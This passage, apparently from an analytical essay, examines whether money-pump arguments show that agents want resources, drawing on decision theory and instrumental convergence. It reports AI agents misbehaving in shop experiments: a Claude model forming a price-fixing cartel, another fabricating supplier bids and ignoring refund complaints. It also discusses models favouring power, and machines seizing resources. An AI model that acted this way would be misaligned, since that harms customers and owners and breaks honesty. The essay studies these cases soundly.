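Betting prices would change only modestly as a result. Someone who thinks such a decline in health is 30% likely, and that it would make a dollar worth 10% less to them, will pay up to 27.8 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. If a dollar would be worth 25% less, the limit is 24.3 cents. An observer who took either price for the person's belief would be wrong by a few percentage points. Money would still be worth having whether the person was healthy or sick.

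Later studies disagree even about the direction of the effect. *Fit to consume* (Leive and Sun, 2025) followed 12,742 people aged 45 to 75 in Singapore through a monthly survey between 2015 and 2019. When people's health worsened by one standard deviation, they spent 10% less on everyday goods and services, with sharp drops in food, dining out and holidays. Leive and Sun infer that extra consumption is worth 3.5% more for each standard deviation of better health. People with more in their compulsory medical savings accounts cut their spending by about as much as the rest, which suggests that people cut back because they wanted less, not because treatment had left them short of cash. *Old Age Risks, Consumption, and Insurance* (Blundell, Borella and colleagues, 2024) likewise finds that spending among Americans over 65 responds to bad health mainly because illness reduces the value of spending.

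De Donder and colleagues list six studies that reach the opposite conclusion, including one in which older Americans wanted more money if they became disabled. People in poor health may have less use for travel but more for home adaptations and care. Using a European survey of older adults, De Donder and colleagues find that poor health lowers the value of extra consumption for people with low incomes and raises it for those with the very highest incomes. They suggest that earlier studies disagree partly because those studies averaged over people with different incomes.

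None of this research infers both beliefs and values from choices alone. Finkelstein and colleagues use reported well-being, so they must assume that a given difference in people's answers represents the same difference in utility whether those people are ill or well. Leive and Sun start from choices, but they supply the chances of falling ill and dying, along with people's attitudes to risk, as separate inputs to their model. Economists can therefore estimate the value of money in illness by using information that a bookmaker lacks.

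### Separating beliefs from values

Theorists have also tried to recover an agent's beliefs from its preferences without happiness surveys. One idea is to pay people in something other than money. In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith imagined an umpire who hides a small diamond at random in a kilogram of worthless beeswax and gives each of two players half of the wax to use as stakes. After the betting, the umpire melts the wax, and the player whose wax contained the diamond keeps it. Each gram is in effect a lottery ticket with a one in 1,000 chance of winning the diamond.

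A player who maximizes expected utility values wax in proportion to its weight, which removes the problems of diminishing value and of combining bets. But Smith also has to assume that the diamond is worth the same in every state. If the farmer's neighbour wants the diamond only so that he can sell it and buy a boat, it too is worth half as much to him in a drought. He will then stake up to 17.6 grams to win 100 if there is a drought, the same odds as before.

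Frank Ramsey proposed a more radical solution in the 1920s. He started from propositions he called ethically neutral, meaning that their truth makes no difference in itself to how good the world is for the agent. The result of a coin toss is usually neutral in this sense. Suppose the agent prefers one outcome to another. If it doesn't care whether it gets the better outcome on heads and the worse one on tails, or the reverse, Ramsey concludes that it thinks heads and tails equally likely.

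Such a coin can compare gains in different states. Suppose the neighbour is indifferent between these gambles:

- on heads a drought with an extra $100, and on tails a normal year with nothing extra
- on heads a drought with nothing extra, and on tails a normal year with an extra $50

Heads and tails are equally likely, so an extra $100 in a drought must be worth as much to him as an extra $50 in a normal year. To correct his betting prices of 0.176 for drought and 0.824 for a normal year, we divide each by the relative value of a dollar in that state, which is 0.5 in a drought and 1 in a normal year. This gives 0.353 and 0.824. The drought figure is 30% of their total, so he actually believes the probability of drought is 30%.

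Ramsey's method works without a prize of constant value, because its outcomes are whole situations, including whether there is a drought. But it requires the neighbour to have preferences between gambles in which a coin decides the weather, and nobody can offer him such a gamble. Ramsey also assumed in a footnote that, for any proposition whose probability he wanted to measure, worlds of every value include some where it is true and some where it is false. This is reasonable for droughts, since a person can be lucky or unlucky in any weather. Applied to the end of the world, it would require that for every world in which people survive, there is an equally good one in which everyone dies.

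In 1983, the economist Edi Karni, with David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, made the hypothetical element explicit by supposing that an agent can also say what it would choose if the states had given probabilities. If the neighbour imagines that a drought is 50% likely and is then indifferent between $100 in a drought and $50 in a normal year, we again learn that a drought halves the value of money to him. We can then work out from his actual bets how likely he really thinks a drought is. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane used a different kind of hypothetical act, in which a separate random experiment decides both the prize and the state. They proved a theorem, similar to an earlier one of Karni's, that preferences over such acts can determine a unique set of beliefs even if no prize has the same value in every state.

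These proposals assume that the agent values money in the imagined cases just as it does in the real ones. A healthy person asked to imagine being ill may misjudge what they would want, and someone told to suppose that a drought is 50% likely may keep using their own estimate. A bookmaker cannot test the answers by offering the gambles, because he cannot cause a drought if a coin lands heads. An agent could therefore answer inconsistently about the hypothetical cases without losing anything in a trade.

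### Doing without separate beliefs

The decision theorist Robert Nau thinks it is a mistake to search for an agent's "true" probabilities. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had defined a person's probabilities as the rates at which they would bet money, although such rates can also reflect what money is worth to the person in each state. Nau (2001) recounts in *De Finetti was Right* that most later writers tried to separate probabilities from the value of money by introducing hypothetical bets. Nau sides with de Finetti. In Nau's later model, the observable measure of belief is the betting rate for money (17.6% for the neighbour), which economists call a risk-neutral probability.

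He can make many decisions with this number alone, and so can the farmer, whose betting rate is 18.2%. Suppose she can buy a water tank for $80, and that in a drought the tank would be worth as much to her as an extra $500. At her betting rate, $500 in a drought is worth about $91 for certain, so she should buy the tank. Calculating with her beliefs and values separately gives the same answer. The benefit is 0.1 × 2 × 500, or 100 units, and the cost is 80 × (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1), or 88 units.

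Betting rates also follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, provided that the evidence does not change what money is worth. Suppose forecasters predict a dry summer before 80% of droughts and 20% of normal years, and they have just predicted one. The neighbour's belief rises from 30% to 63%. If a dollar is still worth half as much to him in a drought, he will now pay up to 46 cents for a $1 ticket. Applying Bayes' rule directly to his old rate of 17.6% also gives 46%, so an observer can predict his new price without knowing his belief.

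Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, take the absence of arbitrage as the fundamental principle of economic rationality. They argue that where people can use money to measure and exchange things, this principle amounts to maximizing expected utility in personal decisions and to equilibrium in markets. In their view, individuals have adapted to the market and so only appear to be optimizing deliberately.

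This approach suits exploitation arguments because a trader seeking a guaranteed profit needs to know only the agent's odds, so it doesn't matter that the agent's beliefs are hard to infer. However, the agent still has to want money.

Betting rates also fail to show how likely someone thinks a state is if money would be worthless in it. The farmer could treat the tank as equivalent to $500 in a drought, but no sum of money would compensate anyone for anything after the end of the world. Someone who thinks the end of the world is 50% likely and someone who thinks it is impossible therefore both have a betting rate of zero for it. But the first might give most of their savings today to a project that could prevent it, while the second would give nothing.

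## Agents that do not want the resource

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes Robert, a hospital administrator who has a budget of $100 million and no use for money except to save lives. Training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and should save 100 lives. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and will save 3, and a liver transplant for a five-year-old costs $1 million and will save 1. If Robert saves as many lives as he can, his choices will be consistent with some price per life, such as $500,000. Leaving aside options that exceed his remaining budget, he funds everything that saves lives for less than that and turns down everything that costs more per life, including the transplant.

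Robert need not have an exact price per life in mind. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, refuses every option that costs more than $600,000, and has no options in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. But at $500,000 per life, a swindler who takes $1 million from him prevents him from saving two lives. Robert therefore has as much reason to guard the money as someone who wants it for its own sake.

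### Leftover money

Now suppose all the options that would save anyone cost $60 million in total. Robert funds them all, including Johnny's transplant, and has $40 million left. If a supplier charges him $2 million for a liver he could have bought elsewhere for $1 million, nobody dies as a result. He could waste the whole $40 million without losing anything he values.

Yudkowsky claims that if no dollar value of a life fits Robert's choices, he could have saved more people with the same money. This holds only if Robert's last dollar still has a use, so it fails when he has money left over. Any finite price per life would make each dollar worth some fraction of a life, and overpaying for the liver would then be a mistake. No finite price therefore fits the purchase, yet Robert could not have saved anyone else by spending the money differently.

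Even a tight budget can leave money with no use. Suppose Robert has $4 million left, and the only remaining option costs $5 million and would save 15 lives. Losing the $4 million wouldn't change how many lives he can save, but gaining another $1 million would let him save 15 more. He therefore wants more money but doesn't mind losing what he has left. Real hospitals rarely face such a clear-cut case, because they may need leftover money next year, for example in an epidemic. But whether a loss harms Robert depends on what he could still have bought, which a trader can't tell from the payment alone.

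### Indifference and aversion

The diner who pays a penny for pineapple pizza is in a similar position to Robert. Even if the diner doesn't value pennies for their own sake, it has a reason to want them as long as they can buy toppings it prefers. It would be indifferent to losing a penny only if it had more than it would ever need or expected no further offers worth paying for.

Losing pennies to a money pump does not harm a diner that does not want money. This is true whether or not its preferences among toppings are cyclic, so calling the diner unexploitable gives no information about those preferences. To test them, the trader must find something else the diner wants and can lose, such as time or the heat of the slice. If the diner loses neither in any series of offers, that is some evidence that its preferences among toppings are consistent.

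Indifference to pennies can also hurt a diner that is wrong about the future. The diner will hand over all its pennies for the slightest improvement in its topping, so it can't pay if the seller later offers something it wants much more.

An agent that prefers to have fewer pennies gains from the usual pump, but a trader can harm it by reversing the payment. The trader gives the diner a penny along with the pineapple slice. The diner accepts if its preference for pineapple over mushroom outweighs its dislike of the extra penny. It then makes the two free swaps, to onion and back to mushroom, and ends up with its original slice and one more penny, which it likes less than what it started with. It has followed a dominated strategy because of its cyclic preferences, just as the original argument claims.

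The trader loses a penny, so nobody looking for a profit would run the reverse pump. But if we replace the penny with a bag of rubbish, the trader is glad to be rid of it and the diner is stuck with it. The agent's preferences determine whether it has suffered a loss, but a trader has a motive to inflict that loss only if the trader prefers the result. In a market, people who want money will exploit agents that waste it, but they may not exploit other inconsistencies. The reverse pump doesn't harm the diner if the diner can freely throw away the penny or the rubbish.

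### Paying for the journey

A money pump does not harm an agent that values what happens along the way more than the money it pays. For example, a tourist pays $60 for a bus tour that ends where it began because seeing the city is worth more than $60 to them. Arbital uses circular taxi rides as an example of waste, and the tour differs from them only in that the passenger values the ride.

How informative it is to call the tourist unexploitable depends on when we attribute the taste for sightseeing. An observer who watches someone travel in a circle and then decides that the person must like circles could have explained any route the same way. Saying beforehand that the tourist likes sights leads to some predictions. The tourist will probably not pay for a second lap straight after the first, or for a bus with no windows. The tourist should also prefer to pay only $50 for the same ride. This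 last prediction applies the resource premise to whole journeys instead of final holdings.

Preferences among journeys can be cyclic too. Suppose the tourist prefers a harbour tour to a castle tour, the castle tour to a market tour, and the market tour to the harbour tour. Before any bus leaves, a ticket seller can charge $1 for each exchange until the tourist holds the original ticket and has $3 less. This harms the tourist, unless the tourist also enjoys exchanging tickets. We could assume that enjoyment, and then assume a taste for whatever scheme the seller tries next. Each added taste means that another money pump no longer harms the tourist, but it also removes a prediction about what the tourist will do.

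The resource premise is harder to apply to an agent who values the payment itself. Someone who gives $100 to charity as a sacrifice would not prefer to give $50, because that would be a smaller sacrifice. The premise compares two outcomes that differ only in money, but no such pair exists for this donation, because removing the payment also removes the sacrifice, which the donor values. The same donor may still object to losing $100 from a coat pocket. An observer therefore has to know which payments the agent wants to make before treating any of them as losses.

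### Absolute prohibitions

Some agents might refuse certain acts whatever they stood to gain. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes training AI systems this way and gives a model of how they would choose. The model assigns each act an expected duty score, which falls as the chance or severity of breaking a duty rises. The agent rounds each score to the nearest multiple of some number *n* and picks the act with the highest rounded score. It uses ordinary expected value only to break ties. In symbols, it prefers act *a* to act *b* if

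round(E[*D*(*a*)]) > round(E[*D*(*b*)]), or the two are equal and E[*V*(*a*)] > E[*V*(*b*)]

where *D* is duty and *V* is value. Without the rounding, an agent forbidden to kill could never drive to the supermarket, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. Let one killing count as −1 and let *n* be 0.1. A one-in-a-million risk of killing one person then rounds to zero, and the agent may drive. The same risk of killing a billion people scores −1,000, so the prohibition still applies.

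These agents do not maximize expected value. Barrington's example is Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and only one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her slightly.

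If Ronnie knew that the first chamber was loaded, his duty would forbid him to pull the trigger. If he knew that it was empty, he wouldn't pull it either, because he would frighten Amber for nothing. But he doesn't know, and the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, so his duty doesn't forbid him to pull it. He therefore decides by comparing the value of the outcomes, and he pulls the trigger because a 1% chance of saving many people outweighs a fright. This violates the sure-thing principle, according to which, if you would make the same choice however an uncertainty turned out, you should also make that choice while you are uncertain. Barrington treats the principle as equivalent to independence.

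A trader can exploit this with a switch, as in the pump built on Allais's choices. The switch starts at "don't pull", and Ronnie pays a penny to move it to "pull". The trader then tells him which chamber is loaded. Whatever the answer, Ronnie pays another penny to move the switch back, provided that sparing Amber a fright is worth a penny to him. He has broken no duty, but he has two pennies less than if he had left the switch alone. If he wants pennies, he is worse off by his own standards. An absolute rule therefore gives an agent no general protection from pumps, because the pump works on whatever the rule leaves open.

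Ronnie could avoid this loss by foreseeing the second offer. He might then pay the trader not to tell him about the chamber. That would be odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, since he would get to pull the trigger in return. Barrington argues that absolutist AIs will not behave irrationally and that their environment will not pressure them to become expected value maximizers. For an agent like Ronnie, the strength of any such pressure would depend on how often someone could make both offers and whether he foresaw the second.

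A rule-bound agent can also suffer a loss that doesn't involve money. For example, an act that would certainly kill someone can be split into 100 acts that each contribute a 1% chance of the death. The agent would refuse the single act, but it accepts each of the 100 because each risk rounds to zero, and so it ends up doing what its duty forbids. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken a risk, so that it stops partway through. Calling the repaired agent unexploitable is informative because it rules out a specific series of choices. The argument still needs a premise like the one about pennies, in this case that the agent prefers fewer killings to more.

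### Rivals

For some agents, the harm from a money pump depends on who gets the money. Imagine two shopkeepers who each care only about how much more money they have than the other. If one pays a penny into a money pump, the gap between them changes by a penny when a stranger runs the pump and by two pennies when the rival does. The resource premise holds for both shopkeepers, since each wants more money if the other's holdings stay the same.

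Two rival shopkeepers who each care only about how much richer they are than the other can both lose a lot of money without minding. Suppose a vandal charges $1 to destroy $2 worth of a competitor's stock. Each shopkeeper hires him, because spending $1 to cost the rival $2 improves the gap by $1. Afterwards each is $3 poorer and the gap is unchanged. An observer who measured the loss in dollars would conclude that the vandal had exploited both shopkeepers, but neither is worse off by their own standard.

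We can test this account. If the shopkeepers care only about the gap between their wealth, neither should pay $1 to destroy 50 cents' worth of the other's stock, and each should be indifferent to a tax that takes the same sum from both. We could not test the account if we named a new rival each time a shopkeeper wasted money.

### When the money belongs to someone else

An AI system usually handles money that belongs to somebody else, so the money's owner can suffer a loss without the system losing anything it wants. Likewise, if a swindler took Robert's leftover $40 million, Robert would lose nothing he cared about, but the hospital's funders would probably be furious.

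An owner who wants money has a reason to retrain a system that wastes it, even if the system doesn't want money. This supports the prediction that capable AI will be consistent. But the pressure on the system comes from the owner's preferences, so it applies only to losses the owner can detect and wants to prevent. Because that pressure is to serve the owner's finances, the system may learn to handle money well without valuing money itself.

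Owners may not notice what they lose. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a one-week experiment in which copies of the company's Claude language models bought and sold goods for employees in an office marketplace. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 employees took part. Sellers represented by the stronger model, Opus 4.5, earned on average $2.68 more per item than those represented by the weaker Haiku 4.5, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The employees did not clearly notice when a weaker model put them at a disadvantage, so they would have had little reason to ask anyone to correct it.

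### A shop that lost money

In 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Claudius was told that its task was to generate profits and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves.

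The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes at a loss and gave one away. Customers talked it into offering discount codes, including 25% off for Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned the employee discount, Claudius announced it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days.

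The business bore these losses, which have several possible explanations. Claudius may have cared more about pleasing customers than about profit, in which case selling a customer a cheap cube gave it something it wanted. It may have wanted profit but been bad at making it, since it often quoted prices without researching costs. Or it may have had no stable preference between the two. Anthropic speculated that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

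Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) gives some evidence about these explanations. In the second phase, the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and expanded the business to New York and London. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock. New prompts made it check prices and delivery times before replying to a request, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. This suggests that ignorance of costs caused some of the earlier losses, because a shopkeeper indifferent to profit would have had no reason to use the information. But the model, the tools and the instructions changed at about the same time, and customers had begun to tire of asking for deals.

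Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Ignorance of costs alone does not easily explain why the generosity shifted to refunds and credits. Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness led the models to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

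Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop. A Hebrew version of the newspaper's account, Globes' *This is what happened when an AI agent was put in charge of the office snack machine*, says that Claudius started with $1,000 and lost more than that after giving away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5. One reporter exchanged over 140 messages with Claudius to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a free giveaway. It had bought the PlayStation because someone convinced it that the purchase was necessary for marketing. An agent that buys a games console because it expects more sales may well want money, but it has a false belief about how to get it.

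Claude models have made a lot of money in a simulated version of the vending business. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average across five runs. In a separate mode, where it competed with other AI-run machines, it formed a cartel to fix prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 later averaged $11,182 after Andon Labs told it to make more money than the other models. The model fabricated supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

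These were stronger models in a different setting, so the comparison with the office shop is imperfect. Opus 5's simulated profits don't prove that it wants money, just as Claudius's losses in the office don't prove that it was indifferent to money. Both models had instructions to make a profit, and a model that only wants to follow instructions would try to make one. A better test of the resource premise would offer a model running a shop the same product from two equally reliable suppliers at different prices. If it consistently chose the cheaper supplier when no instruction mentioned profit, we would have some evidence that it prefers the shop to have more money, but we still wouldn't know whether it wanted any for itself.

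### Asking language models what they want

Researchers can also ask a model directly which outcomes it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, including "You receive $10", "You receive $500,000", a gift of 10 terabytes of cloud storage and a job as a fry cook. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only A or B as an answer. They asked most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

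The researchers then looked for utilities that would fit the answers. Their statistical model gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and predicts that the language model will choose *x* over *y* with probability

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the prediction is 50%. The fit was better for larger models, and for the largest of them fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. This test finds cycles by asking about all three pairs, without charging anyone a penny, so it does not need the resource premise.

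One of their experiments comes closer to testing the premise. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum, from $500 to $30,000, after a delay of one month to five years. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model would value the same as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, also found in people, in which value drops quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones.

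Estimating such a curve only makes sense if the model switches to the later payment once that payment is large enough, as an agent that wants more money would. The researchers left models without consistent curves out of the main analysis. The results therefore show that some models answer as if more money is better, but a model that didn't care about money would probably have been among those left out.

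Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some things as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios in which either of two starting situations could lead to a good or a bad ending. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a starting situation with a 70% chance of the good ending should be worth 0.7. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as when hard work reduced the chance of a promotion. Models can therefore rank a situation by what it is likely to lead to, which is how Robert values money. But a model could do this in all 20 scenarios and still have no use for money in its own circumstances.

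The researchers also scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them non-coercive power, and this tendency did not change with capability. The more capable models were generally strongly averse to coercive power, with some exceptions. If power counts as a resource, these models generally preferred more non-coercive power but less coercive power.

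All these results depend on whether the answers reflect the models' own preferences. A language model has no bank account, so when it prefers to receive $500,000, it may be answering as a typical person would. The models' rankings were stable across seven languages and several wordings of the question, and the researchers could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. This is evidence against random answers, but a model consistently playing a human character might pass the same checks.

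Mazeika and colleagues' treatment of indifference is also open to doubt. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it often chose A regardless of which outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. They interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when forced to choose, and they found that counting such answers as 50–50 made the utilities fit much better. But a model might also choose the same letter because it neither prefers one outcome nor values the two equally. Adding $1 to one outcome might distinguish the two cases, since only an indifferent model would be sure to switch to it. Like the penny added to the fruit shopper's bundle, though, this works only if the model wants the money.

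Real payments would remove some of the doubt about hypothetical payments. But if Claude Opus 4.6 really chose the donation in Mallen's test because giving to charity seemed right, it valued the $50 for what the charity could do with it. It would then have had no reason to want $50 that it could neither spend nor give away.

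## Does instrumental convergence show that agents want resources?

Robert wanted money only because it could save lives, and the diner may want pennies only because they buy toppings. Nearly every agent may likewise want resources as a means to its goals. If money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal, we could expect a capable agent to want them even if we knew nothing else about it. Writers on AI call this claim instrumental convergence. If it is true, it might supply the resource premise, which exploitation arguments usually take for granted.

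### The claim

The idea predates the term "instrumental convergence". In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) recount the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build computers to search for a proof. In 2008, Omohundro generalized the idea to sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He argued that they would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

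Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could spend money on chess books and tutors. It will therefore want both, and want them early, so it can use them for longer and keep others from using them first.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls a value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. He infers that many intelligent agents will pursue convergent values, and lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to file their tax returns,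 but they file them to stay out of trouble.

Bostrom combines this claim with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. We can't predict that it will want money by assuming it is like us, so he asks what would help it count the sand.

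People acquire far more than they need partly to gain status and friends. A machine with no rivals or neighbours would lack that motive, but Bostrom argues that it could still have reason to go beyond a modest level of resources, because advanced technology could convert matter and energy into whatever served its goal. Getting more would also take very little effort once the machine could build space probes that copy themselves, since one successful probe would be enough to colonize much of the universe. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources added very little. An agent that only had to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made them properly, much as the greenhouse agent could keep buying insurance. Bostrom says that this holds only if doing so has no relevant downside for the agent.

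He adds that agents without such technology may find that more resources aren't worth what it takes to get them, and that an agent that arrives late among powerful rivals may find nothing left to take. He also doesn't think Dutch books give agents much reason to be consistent. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that refuses all bets, loses little by having incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them.

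### Drawing an agent at random

Bostrom's phrase "a wide range of final goals" is vague, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes it precise enough to prove theorems about. He mainly studies power, meaning the ability to influence outcomes, and treats resources as one source of it.

He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, a diagram in which choices and chance events branch until each path ends in an outcome. Suppose an AI agent can influence what a town builds on an empty site: a library, a park or a car park. The agent first accepts or declines a campaign budget, then picks a project to support. The town then builds one of the three at random, with probabilities that depend on the agent's choices.

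A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might reach, which can include choosing at random. Each strategy produces a lottery, which is a list of the outcomes and their probabilities. Suppose that if the agent declines the budget, the project it supports has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each. By picking its project at random, the agent can also produce any mixture of the three resulting lotteries, so it can reach every lottery that gives each project at least a 25% chance. Suppose that if it accepts the budget, the project it supports has a 60% chance and the others have 20% each. It can then reach every lottery that gives each project at least a 20% chance.

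The agent assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and takes the branch that contains the lottery with the highest expected utility. Since we don't know its goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random. He leaves the method of drawing open, apart from three conditions:

- Exchanging the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change how likely the function is, so no outcome is the favourite in advance.
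- No region of possible utility functions, however small, has zero probability.
- The probability that the agent values every outcome equally is zero.

He then defines three strengths of convergence for a ranking of branches, such as a ranking by how much money they give the agent. When a random agent chooses between a higher branch and a lower one, the ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to take the higher branch as the lower, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it takes the higher branch with probability 1. Each must hold for every method of drawing that meets the three conditions. An agent that values two branches equally picks between them at random.

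### A budget that helps with every project

Suppose the agent values the library at 1, the park at 0.4 and the car park at 0. Without the budget, its best option is to support the library, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.6. With the budget, its expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.68.

We can do the same calculation for any agent. Let *b* be the utility of its favourite project and *a* the average utility of the other two. The budget moves 10 percentage points of probability from the other two projects to the favourite, so the agent gains

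0.1 × (*b* − *a*)

This is positive unless the agent values all three projects equally. We need not know which project it prefers, or by how much.

Tarsney's second proposition generalizes the example. One branch expands on another in every direction if each lottery in the smaller set lies strictly inside the larger set, meaning that the agent could change the lottery's probabilities slightly in any way and stay within the larger set. According to the proposition, a preference for branches that are larger in this sense is absolutely convergent. The proof starts with the best lottery the agent could get from the smaller set. Because the agent doesn't value all outcomes equally, it can improve this lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The improved lottery is still in the larger set, so the larger set contains a lottery better than any in the smaller one.

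Tarsney shows that the agent will also accept a small enough risk of a worse outcome to get the larger set. In the example, suppose that accepting the budget carries a risk that the town builds the agent's least favourite project straight away. An agent that likes only one project will accept a risk of up to 1 in 6. An agent that likes two projects equally and dislikes the third will accept up to 1 in 16. All other agents that aren't completely indifferent have limits between these two.

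### Books that help only with the library

If the agent is offered a donation of books instead of the budget, accepting it and supporting the library gives the library a 60% chance and the other projects 20% each. The books don't help the park or the car park, each of which still has a 50% chance if the agent supports it. An agent that wants only the park has an expected utility of 0.5 with or without the books, so it gains nothing from them.

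The branch with the books contains every lottery in the branch without them, as well as some new ones. Tarsney's first proposition is that a preference for such a branch is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

No agent in Tarsney's framework can do worse with the larger set, because its best lottery from the smaller set is still available. Tarsney also has to show that some agents do better. A theorem of geometry guarantees that, for any new lottery, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set. In the example, this could be the utility function of an agent that wants only the library. Small changes to the function won't reverse that ranking, and the second condition on the draw gives functions near it a positive probability. Agents that gain always take the larger set and the rest choose at random, so overall more than half take it.

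But most agents may still not want the books. Tarsney notes that we can calculate exact probabilities if we assume a distribution for the utilities. Suppose each project's utility is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Then about 38% of agents gain from the books. These are the agents that like the library best, plus a few that like it almost as much as their favourite. The other 62% are indifferent. If half of those take the books anyway, 69% of all agents take them.

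Although 69% of agents accept the books, only about 38% gain from them. Acceptance would fall to that level if the trader asked for even a tiny amount of another good the agents cared about in return. The 69% acceptance rate therefore overstates how many agents want the books, and the resource premise is true only of those that gain.

### What the proofs take for granted

Tarsney's propositions depend on several assumptions:

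- The agent maximizes expected utility. One common defence of this assumption is that other agents are exploitable, a defence that Tarsney doubts.
- The agent cares only about final outcomes. It doesn't mind how they come about, and it expects its utilities to stay the same.
- There is no chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney's reason is that a system with no preferences hardly seems to count as an agent.
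- For the second proposition, the resource has to help with every end the agent might have. Tarsney says that assuming this about money, energy or computing power involves "quite a bit of idealization".

The third assumption excludes the constant utility function, which could rationalize any behaviour. It doesn't exclude agents such as Robert with his leftover $40 million.

Tarsney points out that if the second assumption is false, an agent might dislike power in itself, and if this dislike could be arbitrarily strong, no preference could be absolutely convergent. But if we know nothing about the agent, it seems just as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. He therefore thinks that the weak and strict forms of convergence may survive, though he leaves a full treatment to future work. Similarly, if as many agents love holding coins as hate it, the coins' usefulness will still lead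 more agents to want them than not.

Tarsney adds that his propositions will rarely rank the options real agents face, because nearly every choice opens some possibilities and closes others. Suppose that instead of the budget, the town offers the agent a veto over any one project, and each of the other two then has a 50% chance. An agent that wants only the library prefers the budget, which gives it an expected utility of 0.6 instead of 0.5, but an agent that would be happy with anything except the car park prefers the veto, which gives it 1 instead of 0.8. Tarsney uses a case of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of branches can be convergent.

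This limitation matters less for money pumps, because the agent doesn't have to choose between money and something else at the end. The diner finishes with the same slice and one penny less. If it can throw a penny away freely, every lottery available to it with nine pennies is also available with ten. So an agent that cares only about the outcomes it can reach with each holding can't be better off without the penny. But it may be no worse off either, and step 3 of the argument requires it to be worse off.

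### One penny at a time

Tarsney's second proposition would establish strict monotonicity if each extra unit of the resource expanded the agent's options in every direction, in every state and however much the agent already had. The campaign budget shows that a useful resource can fail to do this.

Suppose the budget is $1,000, the price of the only advertisement the agent can buy. The advertisement would raise its favourite project's chances from 50% to 60%, but anything less than $1,000 buys nothing. An agent that has $1,500 and expects no other use for the money would not mind losing $500. Nearly every agent wants the budget, but would be indifferent to losing a dollar from most of the amounts it could hold.

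An agent can also reach a point where more resources would not help it. Tarsney describes the extreme case of an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty. No resource could give that agent a better lottery, so it would be satiated in all resources. A real agent is very unlikely to get that far, but one with a narrow goal may much sooner come close to guaranteeing the one outcome it cares about.

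However, if a resource does help with every end, the second proposition gives exploitation arguments one good that nearly every possible agent wants, which is more than a particular money pump requires.

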